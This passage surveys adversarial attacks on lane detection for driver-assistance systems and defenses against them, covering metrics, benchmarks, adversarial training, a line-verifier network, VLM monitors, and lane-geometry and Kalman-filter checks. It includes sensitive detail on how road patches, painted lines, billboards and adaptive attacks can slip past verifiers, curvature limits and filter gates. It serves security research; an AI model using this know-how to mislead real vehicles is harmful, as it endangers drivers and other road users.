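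An error within the 20-pixel tolerance can still be dangerous. Suppose the road is straight but the detected lane bends with a radius of 500 m, an error that can take a car out of a highway lane in less than a second. At d metres ahead, the sideways error is 0.001d² metres, or 0.9d pixels for a camera with a focal length of 900 pixels. Every point nearer than 22 m would therefore count as correct. The scores also give the lines of neighbouring lanes as much weight as those of the car's own lane.

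Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, proposed measuring the driving directly. Their end-to-end lateral deviation, or E2E-LD, is

max_{t ≤ T} |L_t − C_t|

where L_t is the car's sideways position at time t and C_t is the position of the lane center. Despite its name, it is the largest lateral offset that the car reaches in a closed-loop test of length T, here 20 frames or one second. They calculated it for 100 one-second highway clips and labelled the lane lines in all 2,000 frames by hand, so that they could compare it with the usual scores on the same images.

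Without an attack, the four networks' average E2E-LD was between 0.18 and 0.21 m, although their accuracy ranged from 78 to 93%. Under attack, the average was 0.38 m for PolyLaneNet, 0.48 m for SCNN, 0.58 m for UltraFast and 0.72 m for LaneATT. SCNN had the highest accuracy with and without an attack, so choosing a network by accuracy would have favored it over PolyLaneNet, which had a lower E2E-LD under attack.

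Sato and Chen also calculated each network's correlation between accuracy and E2E-LD across clips. In normal driving it was between −0.57 and −0.65. They take the negative sign as evidence that recent gains in accuracy may have made driving worse. This seems mistaken. A lower E2E-LD is better, so a negative correlation means that the car drove better on clips where the network was more accurate. The attacks provide stronger evidence against accuracy as a measure of driving performance, because the correlation there was between −0.27 and 0.08. Accuracy thus explains about a third to two-fifths of the variation in E2E-LD in normal driving, but at most 7% under attack.

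In 2021, Sato and Chen reported that LaneATT was the most robust network by the usual scores but the least robust in closed-loop driving. The scores came from TuSimple's images and the driving results from another dataset. In the 2022 tests, which used the same clips for both measures, LaneATT came last under attack in both accuracy and E2E-LD. The change of dataset may therefore partly explain the complete reversal in 2021.

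E2E-LD is too slow to calculate throughout training, because each frame depends on how the car steered in the one before. Sato and Chen therefore designed a substitute called PSLD (per-frame simulated lateral deviation). The network processes one frame and the car steers accordingly. For the following frames, the simulation steers by the true lane center and needs no images. PSLD is the largest lateral offset during this simulation, divided by the number of frames. Its correlation with E2E-LD was 0.38 to 0.93 in normal driving and 0.93 to 0.97 under attack. The attack figures somewhat overstate how well PSLD would work in training, because Sato and Chen calculated it on frames from an attacked drive they had already simulated, and those frames would not exist yet during training.

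E2E-LD also misses some successful attacks. In the MetaDrive tests, some patches kept the network from detecting the lane, and the car braked to a stop in the middle of the lane. With the patch at a fixed place in the image, every attack on SCNN succeeded in this way, and E2E-LD was 0.00 m. Blazevic and colleagues point out that a test also has to record what the car does when the network finds no lane.

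### Benchmarks for shadows, reflections and tire marks

Most robustness benchmarks for lane detection use disturbances that occur without an attacker. For *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 94 scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and rendered 90,292 images. The networks train on 40,000 undisturbed images. The other 50,292 form the test set, which covers 14 types of disturbance at five levels of severity and includes undisturbed versions of the same scenes for comparison.

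The table gives the average loss of accuracy for five networks in the simulator. The last column comes from a separate test of one network, LaneATT, on 1,400 disturbed photographs of real roads.

| Disturbance | Examples | Loss in simulator (points) | Loss on real photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | cracks, repairs, tire marks | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Traffic | vehicles or people hiding the lines | 2.9 | 8.6 |
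| Reflection | low sun or streetlights on a wet road | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Shadow | shadows of fences, rails and wires | 7.4 | 13.6 |

Over all disturbed images, accuracy fell by 5.37 points and the F1 score by 10.70. At the highest severity, accuracy fell by 19 points. The size of the drop is a poor guide for choosing a network, because GANet lost the most accuracy (7.53 points) but was still the most accurate on disturbed images, while SCNN lost the least (4.05 points) and was the least accurate.

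Zhang and colleagues also ran OpenPilot in eight of the scenes. Road damage had reduced the five networks' accuracy the least, yet it made the car deviate by more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames. In one scene, tire marks led the car into a wall. OpenPilot's network was trained on real roads, so the simulator's artificial look may have contributed to these failures. Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in six of eight similar scenes.

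Newer networks score higher on disturbed images, but their scores drop about as much as those of older networks. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark as LanEvil++ and added the networks CLRNet and LaneFormer. On disturbed images, these scored 83% and 85%, higher than any of the original five, after losses of 4.7 and 5.3 points. In a small test with two disturbances at once, GANet lost an average of 8.9 points, up from 7.5 with one disturbance but much less than the sum of two separate losses.

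*MSC-Bench* (2025) tests networks under 16 kinds of sensor failure and bad weather. These include four networks that build lane-level maps from sensor data, but no lane detection networks as such. Snow hurt the mapping networks badly because it covered the features they had to map.

A benchmark of natural disturbances doesn't measure robustness against an attacker. It averages results over scenes that nobody chose to fool a particular network, while an attacker looks for the one pattern that works. The effects also differ greatly in size. Sato and Chen optimized road patches that lowered accuracy on TuSimple's images by 19 points for PolyLaneNet and 51 for UltraFast, with the other two networks in between. LanEvil++ explicitly excludes such attacks.

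### Published attempts at adversarial training

Few researchers have published on adversarial training of lane detection networks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, names just one work on robust training for lane detection, by Blazevic and colleagues.

Bond and Lingg give the most detailed figures. They trained a large segmentation network on 3,082 TuSimple images with noise spread over the whole image. The noise could change each value by up to 8/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4 of 255 brightness levels. They then tested each trained network against an attacker who knew its weights and calculated new noise in 20 small steps, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD).

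Under this attack, the F1 score for lane pixels was 0 after ordinary training and 0.49 after adversarial training. On normal images, adversarial training lowered the F1 score only from 0.59 to 0.58, and a score for how well each detected line overlaps with the true one rose from 0.82 to 0.84. Adversarial training often reduces normal accuracy. Bond and Lingg suspect that it did not here because the network was large and the dataset small, so the noise worked as extra training data. The same may not happen for a carmaker with millions of images.

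The experiment shows that a lane detection network can learn to resist an attack of the kind used in its training. It gives little evidence about road patches, because a stain can differ from the asphalt by 50 brightness levels, more than ten times the limit in training, and at close range a patch can fill over half the image. Bond and Lingg also did not test whether a car would stay in its lane.

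Training against noise does not seem to help with natural disturbances either. Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT and UltraFast against PGD noise and tested them on LanEvil, where accuracy was 1.45% lower than after ordinary training. Another method raised accuracy by 3.76% by taking image regions that drew the network's attention but contained no lane line and pasting them into other training images. An improved version in LanEvil++ raised accuracy by 4.23%. These gains apply to shadows and tire marks, but an attacker could still optimize a patch against the improved network.

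*Securing the Lane* (2025), from Graz University of Technology, comes closest to the threat of adversarial markings on the road. It tests adversarial training against patches, using the same four segmentation networks as *Highway Hijackers*, also in MetaDrive. Adversarial training and Gaussian noise both significantly reduced the attack's success without lowering accuracy, while blurring was less effective.

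The success of Gaussian noise is surprising, because noise at harmless levels gave OpenPilot almost no protection against dirty road patches. The patches in this case may have been more fragile, which would explain the difference. The same university's earlier patches, optimized for a single frame, lost much of their effect when the car moved. If fragility is the reason, adversarial training may also have been tested against a weaker attack than a dirty road patch.

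*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) examined a related task. It tested segmentation networks that earlier work had described as robust and found that several were not robust under a stronger set of attacks. Networks became reasonably robust only when trained exclusively on attacked images, which lowered their accuracy on normal images. Bond and Lingg trained their network only on attacked images but tested it with just one type of attack. Testing with too few attacks is especially a concern for lane detection, because PolyLaneNet resisted its own attacks but failed against LaneATT's.

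The best evidence on adversarial training against patches comes from classifiers. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), the training attack chose both the position and pattern of the patch. This made classifiers of small photographs and traffic signs significantly more robust without reducing normal accuracy. The principle should apply to lane detection, with the attack choosing the car's distance and angle to the patch instead of the patch's position in the image. But a lane detection network has to keep a curve accurate to a few tens of centimetres, frame after frame, while a classifier only has to keep the right label.

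Training time is a further obstacle. Bond and Lingg's adversarial training took 23 to 27 hours, compared with 7 for ordinary training, because each step was slower and the network needed more steps. Neither version included simulated driving, which would take more time, and a carmaker would have to repeat the training for every new version of the network. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) avoids retraining the lane detection network by adversarially training a small separate network to check its lane lines.

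## A second network that checks whether a detected lane line is real

A lane detection network has to be large because it must find an unknown number of lines anywhere in the image. Checking a single line whose position is already known is much easier, because the only possible answers are real and fake. Xu, Ju and Wagner based a defense on this difference in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*. Their lane verification network, or verifier, checks every detected line before the driving software uses it. The verifier needs only the camera image and the line's coordinates, so engineers can add it to an existing lane detection network and retrain the verifier after a new attack without changing the larger network.

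### From a curved line to a straight strip

Perspective and bends give lane lines a different shape in every image. Xu and colleagues remove this variation first:

1. Fit a cubic curve to the points of the detected line.
2. At each pixel along the curve, calculate the slope and cut out a short row of pixels that crosses the curve and is centered on it.
3. Turn every row horizontal and stack the rows into a straight strip.
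4. Resize the strip to 128 by 40 pixels and pass it to the verifier, which labels it real or fake.

If the detected line follows real paint, a bright stripe runs down the middle of the strip, with gaps if the line is dashed. If the detected line is false, the strip shows asphalt or a stripe that drifts toward one edge.

The verifier has three layers. The first two are convolutional, which means that they apply the same filters across the whole strip. Each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and moves three pixels at a time, so the second layer outputs a grid of 14 by 4 blocks, each summarizing a separate area of 9 by 9 pixels. The last layer combines the blocks into one score. The verifier can therefore detect whether something like paint lies in the middle of the strip at each of 14 distances, but it has little capacity for anything more complex.

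A still simpler verifier, with no convolutional layers, did no better than flagging lines at random. It wrongly flagged 4.9% of real lines and missed 96.6% of fake ones.

### Training on curves that veer away

No dataset of fake lane lines existed, so Xu and colleagues made one from TuSimple's highway images. They used the hand-labelled lines as real examples and generated fake ones as curves that start on a real line and veer away from it with distance.

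One real line can produce any number of fakes, so the fakes outnumber the real lines and could dominate the training. Xu and colleagues therefore used focal loss, which in its basic form is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, a common setting, a line with p = 0.9 counts for only 1% of its ordinary loss and a line with p = 0.5 for 25%. Training then concentrates on difficult lines instead of the many easy fakes. Xu and colleagues also used adversarial training, with a heavier penalty for missing a fake line than for rejecting a real one.

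### Detection rates and false alarms

The tests used LaneNet, a segmentation network, and TuSimple's 2,782 test images. Xu and colleagues tried three attacks, all digital:

- A bounded whole-image attack changed every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.
- A fixed-size patch changed a square of 100 by 100 pixels by any amount, like a sticker on the lens.
- A variable-size patch did the same in a square that shrank with distance, like a patch about three feet (0.9 m) wide on the road.

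The verifier's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real lines in a separate set of images. On the test images, it wrongly flagged between 3.9 and 5.3% of real lines. It missed 3.9% of fake lines under the whole-image attack, 0.5% with the fixed-size patch and 1.7% with the variable-size patch. When the attacks also targeted the verifier, it missed 9.8%, 0.5% and 2.3%, respectively.

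These figures depend heavily on the threshold. The table gives the share of fake lines missed when the false positive rate on the test images is exactly the value shown.

| Attack | 1% of real lines flagged | 2% flagged | 5% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, not adaptive | 16.0% | 7.5% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Whole image, adaptive | 49.6% | 21.0% | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| Fixed-size patch, adaptive | 7.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
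| Variable-size patch, adaptive | 9.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A false positive rate of 5% per line is far too high for driving. With two lane lines and 20 frames a second, the verifier would raise an average of two false alarms every second. At 1%, it would still raise one every two and a half seconds, and it would miss half the fake lines from the adaptive whole-image attack. The tests used separate images, so they do not measure how often the same worn line would trigger the verifier repeatedly.

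The verifier adds little delay. It took about 3 milliseconds per image on a graphics card from 2016, and the frame rate fell from 29.8 to 27 frames per second.

Rejecting a fake line also doesn't restore the real one. The whole-image attack erased every real line from LaneNet's output, so the car would have no lane lines once the verifier removed the fakes. Xu and colleagues describe their goal as preventing false confidence and do not say how the car should respond. They did not run a closed-loop test, so we don't know whether the verifier would have kept a car in its lane.

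### An adaptive attack in two stages

An adaptive attacker has to fool LaneNet and the verifier with the same image. Xu and colleagues first changed the image until LaneNet detected a false line. Then they cut out and straightened the strip along that line, changed the strip until the verifier accepted it, and copied these changes back into the image. The second stage did nothing to ensure that LaneNet would still detect the false line.

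There is good evidence that this attack was weak. When Xu and colleagues repeated the two stages up to four times, the verifier missed 4.4% of fake lines, down from 9.8%. Repeating the stages should not make an attack worse, because the attacker can keep the best result so far. Xu and colleagues suggest that the repeated attacks on LaneNet undid some of the changes meant to fool the verifier.

They separated the stages because the straightening step blocks the gradient, the calculation that tells an attacker how to change each pixel. But an attacker can avoid this problem by choosing the false line c in advance and minimizing both losses together:

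min_δ [ L_lane(x + δ, c) + λ L_ver(S_c(x + δ)) ]

Here x is the image and δ is the attacker's change to it. L_lane is small when LaneNet detects c, and L_ver is small when the verifier accepts S_c, the strip cut along c. λ sets the balance between the two. Once c is fixed, cutting out the strip only copies or averages pixels, so the gradient passes through this step. The strip along the line LaneNet detects could differ from S_c, but the two were almost identical under the whole-image attack. Xu and colleagues list a differentiable attack of this kind as future work. Until someone tries one, 90.2% is best read as an upper estimate of the detection rate against an adaptive whole-image attack.

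### Small squares and full-lane patches

The better-looking patch results come from patches that hardly controlled LaneNet. Xu and colleagues measured control as the overlap between the detected lines and the attacker's target, where 1 is a perfect match. The whole-image attack scored 0.720, the fixed-size patch 0.205 and the variable-size patch 0.082. The patches changed LaneNet's output only immediately around them.

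To make the patch attacks more stable, Xu and colleagues cut the strip along the attacker's target line instead of the line that LaneNet detected. As a result, most of the false lines the verifier classified were ones LaneNet had not reported. A 100-pixel square patch covers about a third of the image's height, so much of the strip would show road with no paint in the right place, which is easy to reject. In a car, the strip would follow the line LaneNet detected. If a patch bent only a short piece of that line, most of the strip would contain real paint, and the verifier might well accept it.

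A dirty road patch is a different problem because it can be 5.4 m wide and 36 m or more long, but its effect is in one way easy to detect. If it makes a straight line appear to bend with a radius of 500 m, the false curve is 5 cm off after 7 m, enough to move off a 10 cm wide line, and 40 cm off after 20 m. From there on, the middle of the strip shows stained asphalt, much like the fakes in the training data.

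But the attacker also controls almost all of that asphalt, and can design the stains to pass the verifier. Even stains darker than paint can differ from the road by far more than the 8 brightness levels allowed in the whole-image attack. Dashed lines also help the attacker. On US highways the dashes are usually about 3 m long with 9 m gaps, so the verifier has to accept strips that are three-quarters bare road. How often it would catch a dirty road patch is still unknown, and can't be inferred from the 98% for small patches or the 90% for the whole-image attack.

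### False lines made of real paint or tape

The verifier can do very little about a false line made of road paint or white tape. The false line's strip has a bright stripe down the middle, just as a real line's does. Straightening the strip also removes most of the clues that could show the line is false, such as how sharply it bends, whether it crosses another line and whether it leads off the road.

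Such lines seriously threaten some networks. In examples from Sato and Chen's closed-loop tests, a drawn line made the car veer left when it used LaneATT but not when it used PolyLaneNet. Xu and colleagues suggest tailoring the fake training examples to expected attacks, but this cannot help if the fake and the real line produce the same strip.

A verifier has a better chance against strips of sunlight, because they are bright but keep the texture of asphalt. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reports that filtering the camera image gave only limited protection against them. A verifier trained on such strips might do better, at least where the camera is sharp enough to resolve the texture.

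A check needs information from outside the strip to reject a well-painted false line. Some later networks use the shape of all the detected lanes together. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained a small network to predict when LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around the car, is wrong by more than 0.5 m on average. The small network used 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length, curvature and consistency of width. Given one bad frame and one good frame, it gave the bad one the higher risk score 82.5% of the time. A monitor with access to LaneSegNet's internal features did so 78.0% of the time, and combining both kinds of input did not clearly improve the results.

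The risk scores are useful for ranking frames but too weak to trigger an alarm. After the 40% of frames with the highest scores were rejected, 23% of the remaining frames still had errors above 0.5 m. The test covered only natural errors, and an attacker could try to create a false lane with a steady width and a smooth bend.

*LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) combines lane features with features of the whole image to estimate a lane detection network's F1 score without labels. Its estimates were off by 0.117 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the network's own confidence was almost as good, with an error of 0.130. LanePerf rates segments of about 200 frames, so it suits testing networks in new places and weather, but averaging could easily hide an attack that succeeds in 18 frames.

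### Vision-language models as a second opinion

A vision-language model takes in images and text and outputs text. In principle, it could use the whole scene to reject a freshly painted line that leads into a barrier. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) proposed running one in parallel with the ordinary perception networks. They trained six such models on 6,000 images from the CARLA simulator to answer whether the driver should steer straight, left or right.

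On images with dirty road patches, CLRerNet, a conventional lane detection network, fell from 90.9% to 50.5% accuracy on this task. The best vision-language model, NVILA-8B, fell only from 99.5% to 99.25%, and the other five scored between 78% and 90%. MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models are inherently more robust.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because the patches were not optimized against the vision-language models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) did target such models in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. They made three driving models recommend turning right, toward a concrete barrier, in 76 to 82% of frames by placing a simulated 2 by 1 m billboard beside a highway. The attack required about 6,000 queries per patch and no access to the models' weights. The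 models did not include NVILA-8B and the patch was not on the road, but the result makes it hard to regard robustness as a general property of vision-language models.

Three answers are also too few to check a lane line. Following a false bend with a radius of 500 m takes a car out of a highway lane in about a second but turns the front wheels only about 0.3°, so a correct answer of "straight" would not clearly show that the steering was wrong.

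Speed is improving but still limits what these models can do in a car. NVILA-8B needed 80 milliseconds per answer on a data-center processor, compared with 851 for an older model. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) cut a seven-billion-parameter model's time per answer from 25 seconds to about half a second on a desktop graphics card. The paper proposes running the model once or twice a second alongside the driving software, with a fail-safe system taking over when the model detects an anomaly. Runwal and colleagues consider this fast enough because the hazards they consider develop over seconds. A dirty road patch takes 0.9 seconds on average to make a car leave its lane, so the model would get one or two chances to detect it.

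In a test on road photographs, the model flagged 47% of the images with damaged asphalt, and 83% of its alarms were correct. With one method of compression, it detected only 10.6% of anomalies in video. Better detection of road damage would not solve the problem, because a model that flagged every ordinary repair would keep handing over control unnecessarily.

Calibration can make a vision-language model far more sensitive to unsafe driving. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a small trained score to the model and sets the alarm threshold from labelled examples of safe and unsafe driving. In new CARLA scenarios, this raised the share of unsafe planned paths that triggered an alarm from about 5% to 90% for one model and from 39% to 88% for another. The method's statistical guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled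 ones, but an attacker who knows how the monitor works will look for cases that differ from them.

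## Limits on lane geometry and tracking over time

Xu, Ju and Wagner's verifier straightens each detected line before checking it, which discards the line's shape. But a lane's shape and movement are useful evidence of whether it is real. A real lane has a fairly constant width and nearly parallel lines, bends no more sharply than road engineers allow, and stays in place on the ground as the car drives along it. Software can check all of this using only the lane estimate, the car's speed and its yaw rate (how fast it turns, measured by a gyroscope). These checks need no training and very little computing time. However, their limits must be loose enough to accept every real road, and an attacker can design markings that stay within them.

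### Lane width and parallel lines

US lanes are typically 2.7 to 3.6 m wide, so a width check might accept lanes between 2.5 and 4 m. That check would have rejected the 1.6 m lane in the road test of the Negative Shadow attack.

A width limit also restricts attacks that move only one line. The car steers for the midpoint, so the attacker has to move the line twice as far as the car. To bring the car to the edge of a highway lane, the attacker has to move the line 1.47 m, which leaves a lane 5.07 or 2.13 m wide, and the check rejects both. On a local road, moving the line 0.57 m is enough, which can widen a 2.7 m lane to 3.27 m, a normal width. Comparing the width with that of the last few seconds would catch this. *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control* (2020) describes software that tracks the lane's width along with the car's position and heading.

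Other software uses a road model in which the lines are always parallel. The method in *Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* (2017) fits one curve to the whole road and gives each lane only a sideways offset. If a marking bends one line, the correctly detected lines pull the shared curve back toward the true road.

Checks on lane width and on whether the lines are parallel don't detect a patch that bends both lines by the same amount, because the lines stay parallel and the width doesn't change. The dirty road patch attack could produce such a patch, since it optimizes the path midway between the lines.

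### The clothoid model and the sharpest legal bend

Lane-keeping software often describes the road as a clothoid, a curve whose curvature changes at a constant rate along its length. Engineers use clothoids when designing highways, because a driver can follow one by turning the wheel steadily. *K-SMPC* (2023) gives the usual lane model. Its curvature at distance s along the road is

κ(s) = 2C₂ + 6C₃s

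and integrating this twice gives approximately the cubic that OpenPilot also fits. Its first two coefficients, the lateral offset C₀ and the angle C₁ between the car and the lane, change when the car moves within its lane. C₂ and C₃ describe the road itself, so they should change only as the car travels along it.

Road-design rules set an upper limit on curvature. The formula for the smallest permitted radius, which the University of Idaho's *Minimum Radius* quotes from the American design guide, is

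R_min = V² / (127(e + f))

where V is the speed in km/h, e is the sideways slope of the road (0.10 for 10%) and f is the share of the car's weight that the tires may supply as sideways force. At 70 mph (113 km/h), with e and f both 0.10, the result is 500 m. Caltrans, California's transportation department, lists 1,630 feet (497 m) for this case in its design manual. Texas normally allows a slope of only 6%, and TxDOT's *Horizontal Alignment* gives a minimum of 2,040 feet (622 m).

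Road design rules limit curvature for comfort and practicality. Caltrans cites tests in which new tires on wet concrete reached a side friction of about 0.35 at 60 mph, far more than the 0.12 its designers use at that speed. A car can therefore follow a sharper bend than the rules allow, and a curvature check rejects some false lanes that the car would otherwise try to follow.

### The gentlest dangerous bend

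An illustration shows how little a false lane has to bend. Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s in the center of a straight highway lane. The attacker wants it to reach the lane line, 0.735 m away, within the 2.5 seconds a driver needs to take over. With constant lateral acceleration a, the car moves aT²/2 sideways in time T, so

a = 2 × 0.735 / 2.5² ≈ 0.24 m/s²

Curvature is lateral acceleration divided by speed squared, a relation that *An efficient model-free setting for longitudinal and lateral vehicle control* (2017) uses to calculate a road's course from driving data. At 30 m/s, a lateral acceleration of 0.235 m/s² therefore gives a radius of 30²/0.235, or roughly 3,800 m, almost eight times the minimum radius that Caltrans permits at 70 mph. Caltrans's tables require no more sideways slope for such a bend than a straight road has for drainage. At 20 m ahead, the false line is 5 cm from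 the true one, half the width of a 10 cm lane line.

The table extends the calculation to sharper bends. It assumes that the road is actually straight and that the steering follows the false lane perfectly.

| False bend | Radius | Time to reach the lane line at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpest permitted at 70 mph in California | 497 m | 0.90 s |
| Sharpest normally permitted at 70 mph in Texas | 622 m | 1.0 s |
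| Recommended minimum for urban freeways in California | 914 m | 1.2 s |
| Recommended minimum for rural freeways in California | 1,524 m | 1.6 s |
| Gentlest dangerous bend | 3,800 m | 2.5 s |

A false bend at the legal curvature limit thus works as fast as the average dirty road patch, which took 0.9 seconds in Sato and colleagues' main experiment. A maximum-curvature check would not prevent such an attack and would barely slow it.

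An attacker can also exploit a real bend by making the network report a straight lane. If the bend's radius is 3,800 m or less, the car leaves its lane on the outside just as quickly as it would with a false bend. A limit on curvature cannot reject this error, because a straight line has zero curvature.

Limits on how fast the curvature changes are somewhat more useful, because they rule out a lane that suddenly bends. Suppose the check allows the curvature to rise from zero to that of a 500 m bend over 100 m of road. A car that follows a false clothoid at this limit moves sideways by κ′s³/6 after traveling a distance s, where κ′ is the rate of change of curvature, here 0.00002 per square meter. It reaches the lane line after 60 m, or 2.0 seconds at 30 m/s, so the attack takes more than twice as long as before but still succeeds.

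Real roads make it hard to tighten this limit. Caltrans treats clothoid transitions as optional, so a straight road may lead directly into a circular bend. Texas allows two straight stretches to meet at an angle of up to half a degree with no curve between them. Over 75 m, a half-degree angle produces a sideways shift of 0.65 m, so a false kink only slightly larger than a legal one would take the car to its lane line within 2.5 seconds.

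Limits on lane shape make the attack harder. The car reaches the line after only 27 m on a bend with a 500 m radius, but needs 75 m on the gentlest bend that is still dangerous. The false lane has to persist for most of that distance, so the attacker needs a longer patch, or at least one that takes effect from further away. The patches in Sato and colleagues' main experiment were 24 to 36 m long, although they also tested a 70 m patch in a simulator. A slower attack also gives an attentive driver more time to react.

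### Predicting the lane with a Kalman filter

A lane detection system can also check each frame against earlier ones. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018) reports that curves fitted to single frames were too unreliable for closed-loop driving, so the team smoothed them with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the next lane estimate and then corrects it with the new measurement. The filter predicted that the lane would stay the same apart from some random variation, which the team considered reasonable at low speed and a high frame rate.

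At highway speed, the car's own motion allows a better prediction. Let o be the position of the lane center relative to the car, θ the angle between lane and car, κ the curvature and κ′ its rate of change. In the time Δt between frames, the car travels s = vΔt and turns by ωΔt, where v is its speed and ω its yaw rate. The prediction is then

o⁺ = o + θs + κs²/2 + κ′s³/6 − sωΔt/2

θ⁺ = θ + κs + κ′s² / 2 − ωΔt

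κ⁺ = κ + κ′s

κ′⁺ = κ′

with positions and turns to the left counted as positive. In a steady bend, the road's direction changes at the rate κv, as in the equations of *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018). If the car turns at the same rate, κs and ωΔt cancel out and the angle stays constant.

The residual r is the difference between the new measurement and the prediction. For a single quantity, such as the lateral offset, its expected variance is P + M, where P is the variance of the prediction and M that of the measurement. The filter adds a fraction K of the residual to its prediction:

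K = P / (P + M)

A gate rejects measurements that are too improbable. Gates commonly reject any measurement whose residual is larger than three standard deviations, which affects about 0.3% of normal measurements if the noise follows a bell curve. For several quantities at once, the gate compares rᵀS⁻¹r with a threshold, where r is the vector of residuals and S is their expected covariance matrix. With four quantities, a threshold of 13.3 rejects 1% of normal measurements. When the gate rejects a frame's measurement, the filter keeps its prediction.

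Gates reliably stop sudden jumps. If the lane center appears to move half a meter between two frames, the car would have to be sliding sideways at 10 m/s, which its speed and yaw rate rule out. But an attack can succeed without such a jump.

An attack that moves the car 0.735 m in 0.9 seconds takes 18 frames at 20 frames a second. The car moves about 4 cm per frame on average, from a few millimeters in the first frame to 8 cm in the last. A network that places a 10 cm wide lane line at its edge instead of its middle is off by 5 cm. In Sato and colleagues' simulator, the car strayed less than 2 cm without an attack, so 4 cm might stand out on clean, simulated asphalt. On a real road, worn paint and shadows make the difference between normal driving and an attack much smaller.

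Suppose the predicted lateral offset has a standard deviation of 3 cm and the measurement one of 4 cm. The residual then has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the gate is at 15 cm, and K is 0.36. To shift the filter's estimate by 4 cm per frame, the attacker needs a residual of about 11 cm in each frame, which passes the gate. Independent noise would almost never produce eighteen such residuals in a row on the same side. A CUSUM detector can detect such a run because it adds up residuals over time. However, *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that SAVIOR, a motion-model check suited to drones, performs poorly on cars because their motion is harder to model and the dangerous deviations are much smaller.

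Even adding up residuals may not help if the filter also tracks curvature. After a few frames of one-sided residuals, the filter raises its curvature estimate, and the residuals shrink. The car then steers along the false bend. Because a bend of constant radius looks the same from every point along it, the car's yaw rate matches the false curvature, and the gyroscope reading appears to confirm the bend.

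A better clue is when the bend first appears. A real bend usually comes into view well before the car reaches it, so the curvature under the car should match the camera-based estimate for that place from a second or two earlier. Sato and colleagues optimized their patches for a car that starts 7 m away, a distance it covers in about a quarter of a second at highway speed. If such a patch has no effect from further away, the perceived lane bends with almost no warning, and a filter that stores estimates of the road ahead could detect this. An adaptive attacker would have to bend the perceived lane from a distance, where the patch covers less than 1% of the image. This defense might be promising on open roads, but hills, traffic and darkness often hide the road ahead, leaving few earlier estimates to compare.

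Like an object tracker, the filter also needs a rule for when to discard its old estimate. According to *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), trackers keep a lost object for a set number of frames, so only attacks that last longer matter. If a lane filter resets after ten rejected frames, an attack that normally takes 0.9 seconds may take 1.4 seconds, which is still too fast for the driver to react. Waiting much longer to reset is also dangerous, because a car that drives straight on at the start of a real 497 m bend reaches its lane line in 0.9 seconds.

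### Recurrent networks as learned smoothing

OpenPilot's lane detection network is recurrent, meaning that it carries values over from the previous frame. These values work somewhat like the prediction in a Kalman filter, except that training determines how much the old frames count. The network has no explicit residual for an engineer to inspect and no gate to reject measurements that differ too much from the prediction.

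Using information from earlier frames can make lane detection considerably steadier. *Recursive Video Lane Detection* (2023) describes a network that refines each frame using the previous output and passes the result to the next frame. It reached an F1 score of 0.822, compared with 0.784 for a reduced version. Removing the features that guide it from one frame to the next nearly doubled the flickering rate, which *OMR* (2024) defines as the share of true lane lines that the network detects in only one of two successive frames.

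A low flickering rate is weak evidence of security, because a false lane that persists through the whole attack doesn't flicker. The error counts as a missing lane if the network overlooks the true line in both frames, but calculating that requires a label for the true line.

Smoothing also preserves errors. Suppose each output consists of 80% of the previous estimate and 20% of the new one. If the new frames are all wrong by 1 m, the output is wrong by only 20 cm after the first frame but by 67 cm after five. When the false frames end, a third of the error remains a quarter of a second later. Smoothing therefore delays the effect of a brief attack and may well prolong it, but it hardly weakens an attack that lasts 18 frames.

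Tests on OpenPilot give some direct evidence on whether using older frames helps. The network in version 0.5.9 had a simple recurrent layer, while version 0.7.0 had a more advanced one that can make better use of those frames. The dirty road patch attack succeeded against both versions in all 80 scenarios, taking 0.92 and 0.89 seconds on average. The attack failed in 10% of scenarios against a third version, 0.6.6, which also had the advanced layer but differed in other ways too. Sato and colleagues conclude that the more advanced layer did not increase robustness.

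This is less surprising given that the patches were optimized over the whole sequence of frames, which worked much better than optimizing for many views of a single frame. The attack therefore has to be consistent over time to work at all, so a defense that checks for consistency is checking for a property the attack already largely has.

### Tests of defenses based on consistency

Few tests have measured how well consistency over time protects lane centering. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) comes closest. On images of a straight highway, the attack moved a car running the original OpenPilot at 20 m/s more than 1.5 m sideways. A system that estimates the uncertainty of its lane predictions and plans accordingly reduced this movement by about 67%, and adding results from earlier frames to that defense reduced it further.

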